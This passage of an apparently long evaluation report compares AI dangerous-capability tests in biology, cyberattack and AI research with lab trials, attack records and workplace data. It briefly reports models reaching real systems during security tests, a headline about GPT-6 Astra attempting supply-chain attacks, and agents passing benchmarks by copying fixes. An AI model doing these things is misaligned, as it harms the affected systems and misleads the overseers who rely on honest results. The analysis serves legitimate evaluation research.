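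A repeat trial could distinguish these explanations if it varied other factors as well as access to AI. If the first trial was too small, a larger one with the same models would show a gain. If users got too little out of the models, those with several days of training should do better than those with four hours. If bad advice was the cause, newer models should help even untrained users. If the obstacle is manual skill, none of these changes would make much difference.

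### Newer models

The laboratory result comes from models that are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and cope much better with badly written requests. The researchers expect that future trials with such models could find more uplift. However, an October news report, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), describes UK AI Security Institute tests in which models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

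Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with experts instead of novices, in which 33 biologists with PhD-level training wrote plans for difficult virology work and for a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. The ratio of 1.7 is higher than Active Site's 1.4, but the two trials used different models, users and kinds of work. The newer trial adds to the evidence that AI helps with written planning, but it did not test whether the biologists would have done better in the lab.

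Trials are slow compared with model releases. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work. METR's post proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, so that developers need a new trial only when the predicted uplift approaches a threshold.

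The equation would be the most direct test of whether a biology category predicts anything, but the data it needs hardly exist. Active Site's participants could switch freely between models, so the trial gives one uplift figure for a whole generation of models. Two such trials a year would produce ten figures in five years, too few to estimate the separate contributions of several benchmarks. METR notes in its post that adding another model costs little once a laboratory is running, but estimating each model's uplift separately requires a separate group of participants, and 77 people were too few for even one such estimate.

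### What developers conclude from the tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) treats the model as High in biology and chemistry, the classification for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The company describes this as a precaution and says that further laboratory trials "may ultimately change this conclusion". OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent the same classification in July 2025, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it would help novices.

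OpenAI thinks one of the main bottlenecks for a novice is learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and it uses four written tests to measure this. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct.

| Test | Expert benchmark | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
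| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passes three of the four tests, but its pass on the tacit knowledge test depends entirely on how OpenAI counts refusals. The results on the two protocol tests are more puzzling, because Astra is below the bar on one and far above it on the other, even though both ask for written answers about why a laboratory procedure failed and both set the bar at the 80th-percentile expert. One reason may be that the bars come from only 19 and 12 experts. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the two or three best. A developer using only one of these tests could have judged the same ability to be above or below the bar, depending on which test it chose.

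For the higher Critical level, OpenAI tests computational design by asking models to predict the results of unpublished experiments. Astra fell short on all four of the current tests. This and the troubleshooting results seem to support separating written knowledge from design, though Astra could have fallen short simply because the design thresholds are harder to reach. OpenAI set those thresholds largely from internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts, and says that setting them was difficult.

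In August 2026 Anthropic was more definite about its own model, writing that its assessments showed Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", which it defined as capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes the same model in two forms. The public form, Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards against some biology tasks.

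Benchmarks can still measure progress at this level if their questions are hard enough. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real risks. That belief remains untested until someone compares scores on those tasks with laboratory results.

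In OpenAI's next system card, for GPT-6.2 Astra, one evaluation asked the model to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including operating instruments and recovering from mistakes (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for it. In a separate exercise, two experts in pandemic science found the model weak at inventing new threats. The laboratory simulation assumed an advanced, well-funded facility, where a model can control the equipment directly and the user's manual skill matters less. For someone with access to such a laboratory, much of what Active Site measured as hands-on skill would become a computational task, but a novice with ordinary equipment would still have to do it by hand.

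## Cyber tests compared with realistic networks and recorded attacks

Cyber tests are easier than biology tests to compare with real events. Evaluators can lawfully let a model attack a simulated network from start to finish, and criminals attack real networks every day, so researchers have at least a rough record of outcomes.

### Four levels of realism

The simplest cyber tests are short puzzles in which a model must find a weakness in a small, self-contained system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of puzzles in four tiers of difficulty, and Cybench, a public benchmark, has 40 from professional competitions. Puzzles are cheap to run and easy to score, but every one contains a weakness, which may not be true of a real system.

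Tests of known flaws use real software. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes two recent examples. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in one browser component, with the usual protections switched on. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in more varied software, with the protections off.

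Finding unknown flaws is harder to score, because nobody knows how many there are. If a model finds nothing, it may have failed, or the software may have had no flaws to find. The testing company Irregular partly avoids this problem with FrontierCyber, which gives models concrete goals on real software and hardware.

Simulated company networks, which evaluators call cyber ranges, test longer attacks. The model has to choose a route through many machines, combine dozens of steps and recover when one fails. This level doesn't necessarily require the skills tested at the previous one, since an attacker can take over a network without discovering any new flaw. In the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing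 exposed passwords and keys.

Irregular tested two OpenAI models at several of these levels. The figures below come from its reports *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. CyScenarioBench consists of long attack scenarios similar to cyber ranges.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks solved at least once | 22 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
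| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model solved slightly more of the short tasks at least once, but Irregular judged Astra stronger on all three sets of tests, so Astra probably solved the short tasks more consistently. Counting a task as solved after one success hides such differences. It also overstates how reliably a model completes longer tests. Sol solved 7 of the 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios (64%) at least once, but its average success rate was 27%.

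The difficulty labels also did little to predict the models' performance. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so an evaluator who set a threshold at "Hard" could not assume that those challenges were harder for these models.

### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it also launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure their own software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June and separated the claim about discovering flaws from the claim about exploiting them, which the debate had mixed together.

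The evidence of a jump in exploitation was fairly strong. Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure exploit-building, into a cyber index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, but Anthropic's tests on real software also showed a large improvement over its earlier models.

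Part of the disagreement came from comparing different versions. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Glasswing members received was much stronger. Several benchmarks in the comparison were also near their maximum scores, so they could not measure how much the models differed. In June, models could still score higher on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by the time it was released.

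To measure how well models find flaws in source code, Epoch used field data because it found no public benchmark on which the best models still had room to improve. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers.

But Glasswing also brought up to $100 million in free model use. Organisations that search much harder will find more flaws, even with an old model. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that had reportedly been through several AI scanners, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from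 Mythos Preview. If earlier models had already found most of curl's flaws, the spike in flaws found elsewhere may be due as much to spending as to the new model's ability.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are distinct steps in an attack. To measure them separately, researchers could give an old and a new model the same code and budget, and count the confirmed flaws each one finds. The result would still depend partly on exploitation, because improvement at one step can raise a model's measured performance at the other. For example, Epoch thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can build an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

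### How the cyber index is built

The general index has too few cyber benchmarks to supply the difficulties and slopes that Epoch's other domain indexes reuse. Epoch AI therefore builds the cyber index in these steps:

1. It converts each result to a percentage and adjusts for tasks that appear impossible. On ExploitGym, for example, only an estimated 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the required kind of exploit, so Epoch treats 65% as a full score.
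2. It fits the cyber benchmarks and the general ones together, which gives every benchmark a difficulty and a slope on one scale.
3. As with the other domain indexes, it then re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in the domain alone.
4. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.
5. It repeats the estimate 2,000 times with resampled data to find the range of uncertainty.

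The index's 34 cyber benchmarks come from fewer than 34 independent sources, apparently because each tier, setup and network in the fifteen or so test sets is counted separately. On that count, 15 of the 34 are OpenAI's own simulated networks, and Epoch takes those results from OpenAI's reports on its models. Comparisons between companies therefore rest on a much smaller group of shared tests.

The tests also differ in how many attempts they allow. Most report the average success rate of single attempts, but on OpenAI's networks a model succeeds if any of 16 attempts works. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would score 10% on a single-attempt test and 81% with 16 attempts. The difficulty estimates can account for this difference if each benchmark uses the same rule for every model, but a model's index then depends partly on which benchmarks it was tested on.

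The index is designed to measure cyber skill as a single ability. It combines tests on puzzles, exploits and whole networks with one test of defensive work, so it can't show whether a model is strong in one area and weak in another. It is better suited to spotting a model well above the trend, which is how Epoch used it in June.

### Short tasks as a forecast of network attacks

AISI measures time horizons for cyber tasks much as METR does for software, but it requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

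In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and almost six at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Leaving out any one earlier model changes the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the acceleration did not depend on a single result.

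By then the suite had few hard tasks left. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI has human timings for only a little over a third of the suite's tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, partly tests whether these scores predict performance in longer attacks. It has 32 steps and begins after the attacker has gained access. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that the model finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

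The attempts were uneven, which the averages don't show. If three of the ten attempts reached step 32 and the overall average was 22, the other seven averaged only about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6. This suggests that Mythos Preview met an obstacle somewhere past the middle of the attack and, when it overcame it, went on to finish, though ten attempts are thin evidence.

Two models with similar scores on AISI's short tasks also performed similarly on one of its networks, The Last Ones. On the hardest tier of short tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and the early version of Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Today, and each later completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. It also completed AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which no other model had completed, in 3 of 10. The gap between 6 and 3 successes on The Last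 Ones could easily be chance, since two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about 26% of such comparisons.

Forecasting how often models will succeed is harder than forecasting how they will rank, because the chances at each step multiply. If a model's success rate on short tasks rose from 90% to 98%, its chance of completing an attack with 32 such steps, each independent, would rise from about 3% to 52%. Real models can retry failed steps, so these exact figures do not apply to them, but a small gain on short tasks probably still produces a much larger gain on full attacks.

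AISI also allowed up to 100 million tokens on the networks, 40 times the limit for short tasks, and found that recent models gained the most from extra tokens. The network tests partly measure how well a model uses a large token budget, which the short tasks do not measure.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed models on AISI's networks, a wider gap than on short tasks. If short tasks and networks measured the same ability equally well, the two gaps should be about the same. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. The result also doesn't show whether a model fails on a network because it lacks cyber skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. Difficulty keeping a long plan going would affect long tasks in every field, so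 it would be a poor reason for a separate cyber category.

### A network without a planted route

AISI's newest network, Zero Energy, has no built-in route to success, unlike its earlier ones. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the security company SpecterOps helped build it. AISI spent five months on it and expected it to remain difficult for much longer than it did.

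Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped it.

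Sol had done well on simpler tests, solving all of Irregular's short tasks and nearly completing The Last Ones. An evaluator could not have predicted from those results that it would fail every attempt at Zero Energy while its successor succeeded every time. CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber did separate the two models, but an evaluator who saw the CyScenarioBench score rise from 27% to 59% would have had little reason to expect so large a change on Zero Energy. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so nobody could have used a score on one to forecast the other.

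Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists most of them:

- AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the public versions.
- The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching or responding.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons.
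- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials.

AISI had meant to test whether a model could break in and then take control, but the last condition, an error, put the models in roughly the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the next version will test the two starting points separately. If breaking in from outside is the bottleneck for most attackers, a perfect score from the inside is little evidence that a model can get past it.

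The attack may also have been harder because the models had no internet access and the network had no cloud services or real users, which can give an attacker more ways in. AISI considers the result a lower bound, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 74% on Zero Energy. Because all the attempts were on that one network, they do not give a success rate for company networks in general. Performance may differ from one network to the next, as it can between exercises in an assessment centre, and measuring the difference would require testing more networks.

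AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a rapid advance since April, and AISI says it supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. A model can qualify for that rating through a new kind of attack on a hardened target or by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems. Solving Zero Energy is evidence for the first route. The rating therefore covers two capabilities that the tests measure separately.

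### Attack and vulnerability records

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. These attacks were faster than those by people alone, searched more thoroughly and cost little. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks the NCSC saw. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

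These attacks are very unlike those described by the Critical threshold, which concerns new strategies against hardened targets. They also may not have needed the best models. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, an open model, performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, well short of completing it. If attackers mostly used models at that level, the rise came from models that would have failed AISI's easier network test. This is uncertain because nobody has published how many attackers used resold access to stronger models.

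Vulnerability records cover the stage before an attack, counting flaws that people have found whether or not anyone has exploited them. If the number recorded doubled in a year, from 50,000 to 100,000, and attackers exploited 1% of them in both years, the number exploited would also double, from 500 to 1,000.

The share of flaws that were exploited stayed steady while the number exploited doubled, from 500 to 1,000. That number doesn't show how many attacks took place, since criminals can use one flaw against thousands of organisations or against a single one. The share for the second year may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the most recently recorded flaws.

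Reports from the autumn differ on when attacks began to increase. In late September, officials had seen record numbers of software fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. In early November there was still no comparable rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. These statements may be compatible, because victims often report incidents late and attacks on old weaknesses can increase while attackers ignore newly found ones. Even so, anyone comparing benchmark scores with recorded attacks in October would have concluded that higher scores had made no difference.

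### What else changes along with capability

The number of successful attacks depends on how many people attack, how often each one tries, and how often an attempt works. AI can affect all three. In the invented example below, the first column shows last year and the others show possible versions of this year.

| | Last year | More attempts | Better attempts | More attempts, better defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
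| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts by each | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 1% | 4% | 0.25% |
| **Successful attacks** | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 |

A regulator who counts only successful attacks can't distinguish the second column from the third, and would see no change in the fourth. Yet scores on a benchmark that measures success per attempt should have risen only in the third. The NCSC's account emphasizes speed, persistence and low cost, so it seems closer to the second.

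Attackers' access to models also changes. Because developers restrict their strongest models, criminals may get comparable abilities only months later, when an open model catches up. A study that matched each month's attacks with that month's best score would therefore use the wrong models. It would need to allow for a delay, the length of which would depend on how much resold access attackers had.

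Some of the same abilities also improve defence. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. If a company finds a flaw first and repairs it everywhere, a higher score for finding flaws is associated with fewer attacks. But attackers can learn about a flaw from a published fix and look for it in the systems of customers who are slow to install the update.

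Motive probably changes more slowly. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. But lower costs can still change the choice of victims, because a criminal who wants money will attack a small business once the attack costs less than the likely ransom.

These records would be more useful if they included failed attacks. Decoy systems with unchanging defences would record every attack on them, successful or not, and would remove the effect of better defence. If organisations also reported which models attackers had used, researchers could compare success rates with those models' scores. Until then, researchers can use the records to show that harm is rising and which kinds of attack are responsible, but they can't calculate how cyber scores correlate with harm.

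### One cyber category or several

Some evidence supports a single cyber category. Astra scored higher than Sol on all three of Irregular's sets of tests, and AISI thinks cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If AISI is right, scores on different cyber tests will keep rising together, but they will also rise with scores on software tests, which weakens the case for treating cyberattack as a separate ability. Studies that control for general ability and then compare scores on puzzles, exploits and networks across many models would settle this, but few models have taken all three kinds of test.

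The recorded attacks fit several categories better than one, because different measurements are useful for predicting different kinds of attack. The risk of mass attacks on old weaknesses is best judged by the cost of each success and the performance of cheap models that anyone can run. The risk to hardened targets is best judged by how the strongest models perform on exploitation and network tests. Discovery of weaknesses should be measured separately because it directly benefits defenders, and an increase in this ability may reduce harm if they act before attackers do.

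Avoiding detection is another candidate. The NCSC expects that noisy attacks may become quieter if designers of future tools prioritize stealth. A model that can take over an unwatched network may still fail against a security team, but Zero Energy could not test this. A developer that relied on one cyber score could not tell whether avoiding detection was the step that still held attackers back.

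## Tests of software and AI research compared with results at work

Unlike the other dangerous capabilities, automated AI research harms nobody directly. Developers track it because it could speed up AI development. If a model can do much of the work of improving AI, its developer can build the next model sooner, and that model may be even better at the same work, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Models could then become dangerous in biology or cyberattacks faster than companies can test them or build safeguards, and people might no longer be able to review all the research that models produce.

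Developers are also openly trying to build this capability. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

This category has far more workplace data than the others because the work is lawful and profitable. AI companies keep records of their code and experiments, and software firms that do no AI research have plenty of data on programming. Researchers can also study the work directly, without the kind of harmless substitute that the virus experiments needed. But most of the data is about programming, which is only one part of AI research.

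### Time horizons and tasks that are hard to score

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best models reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

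METR also set tasks that a computer can't score, such as designing new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A model can apparently come close to METR's bar without producing an evaluation that its staff find useful.

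The horizons are uncertain because METR often has to estimate how long people take. In January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A threshold set at a particular number of hours is therefore less reliable than a claim about the pace of improvement.

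Even the pace at which time horizons grow is hard to interpret, because equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

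Task length also leaves much of a model's performance unexplained. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, it would have succeeded about half the time on each task. A useful set of categories would identify what separates the tasks it always completed from those it never did. One possible difference is how messy the tasks are. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that models did worse on tasks that were less tidy and self-contained.

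### Research tasks that people delegate

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish tasks that its own researchers give them. They finish 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a time horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours, though the two figures may be for different models.

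Naam (2026) argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based time horizons are badly misleading. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from Epoch's general index are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for matching models, and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models in September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes.

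Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's 27-hour figure is a 50% horizon. On METR's older tasks, each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. If the same pattern holds here, the matching 80% horizon is about five hours, which is 26 times OpenAI's figure rather than 133 times.

The timings also come from different people. METR times newcomers, whom it compares to freelance contractors, while OpenAI's researchers know their own projects and probably need less time for the same work. Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% are, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If the slope of the success curve stays the same, that alone would cut the 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length.

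These differences could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. OpenAI also found that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. However, its completion rate is a poor measure of progress because researchers choose what to delegate, and the rate can stay flat if they give better models harder work.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

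A study of programming benchmarks comes closer to isolating the effect of checking, because it evaluated the same work in two ways. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests show whether the change fixes the problem. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the change and decide whether to accept it.

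In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 changes written by people that the projects had previously accepted. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes were written by AI. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

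The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The 68% is based on only 47 human changes, so it could plausibly be anything from about 55% to 81%, and the gap anything from roughly 16 to 30 points. Acceptance also seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result disappeared when METR included only the strongest model at each date.

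The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others because they were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. The test scores did not reflect differences in how well the code was written or whether it followed conventions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of the 95 problems (61 and 63), but GPT-5's code was substantially worse in quality.

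METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer normally revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have changed since.

Automatic checks can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that a project's tests can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to confirm one particular solution. METR looked for such cases among changes that had failed the tests and found one wrongly rejected solution in 27 problems. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give examples of scores that were too high or too low, including agents that passed by copying the fix from the project's later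 history and a scoring error that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was. They recommend reading the records of what an agent did, because a score alone can't reveal either kind of error.

### Programmer trials and output at work

Even acceptable code may not save time. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. According to METR, the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, but these scores did not indicate that AI would slow programmers down.

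That result is now out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers refused to work without AI or withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. Finding people willing to work without AI gets harder as it becomes more useful.

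Records of output avoid this problem, but researchers must decide what to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring about serious faults but less so about quality, since a firm rarely reverses code that works but is hard to read. Developers under such an order also have a reason to split one change into two, which raises the count without adding any work.

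MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A large gain in coding speed can produce a small gain in releases. Suppose coding is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The total work falls from 100 units to 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77, so the same team can release 30% more. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56% more. The true share of coding in these projects may be different, and some of the extra activity may have been worthless. But whether the rest of the work limited releases or the extra activity was worthless, a coding score would be a poor forecast of finished software.

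### Conflicting accounts of the pace of research

AI research has a stage that software firms lack, because its product is a more capable model. In October 2026, Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI was automating some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed the above-trend score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

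Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression in an interview weeks later, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If each advance takes more work than the last, AI may contribute a great deal while the rate of progress stays steady. The situation may also have changed between the October report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant help with particular tasks, which the report also acknowledged. To estimate AI's contribution, Google would need to know how fast its research would have gone without it.

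METR concluded in its assessment of Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

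Measuring progress by test scores is also a problem. The evidence of a doubling at Anthropic includes its models' faster progress on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Google's steady rate comes from its own index, and OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), lists its version of Epoch's index among the outputs of research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* raises the possibility that companies have become better mainly at training models for the kinds of tasks in these indexes, which would make progress look faster than it is on other kinds of work. The three measures on which it reports an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

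### Dividing the category by activity or by ease of checking

Evaluators could divide AI research by activity, with separate scores for writing code, running experiments and choosing what to study. They could also divide it by how easy the result is to check. The two divisions partly overlap, because most coding tests have automatic scores and choosing a research direction has no answer key. The table gives a possible test for each combination.

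| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Writing code** | Pass a project's automatic tests | Write a change that maintainers accept |
| **Running experiments** | Make a training program run faster | Judge whether a surprising result is real |
| **Choosing what to study** | Predict which of two finished experiments scored higher | Design an evaluation that researchers would use |

The case for dividing by activity is that any of the three can slow down the others. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If a model could write any program but chose experiments badly, its developer would run more experiments without learning much more from each, just as the software firms wrote much more code than they released. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments for this reason. The division also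 matters for safety, because people still direct the research if a model only writes code, but lose an important opportunity to stop or redirect it if the model also chooses the experiments.

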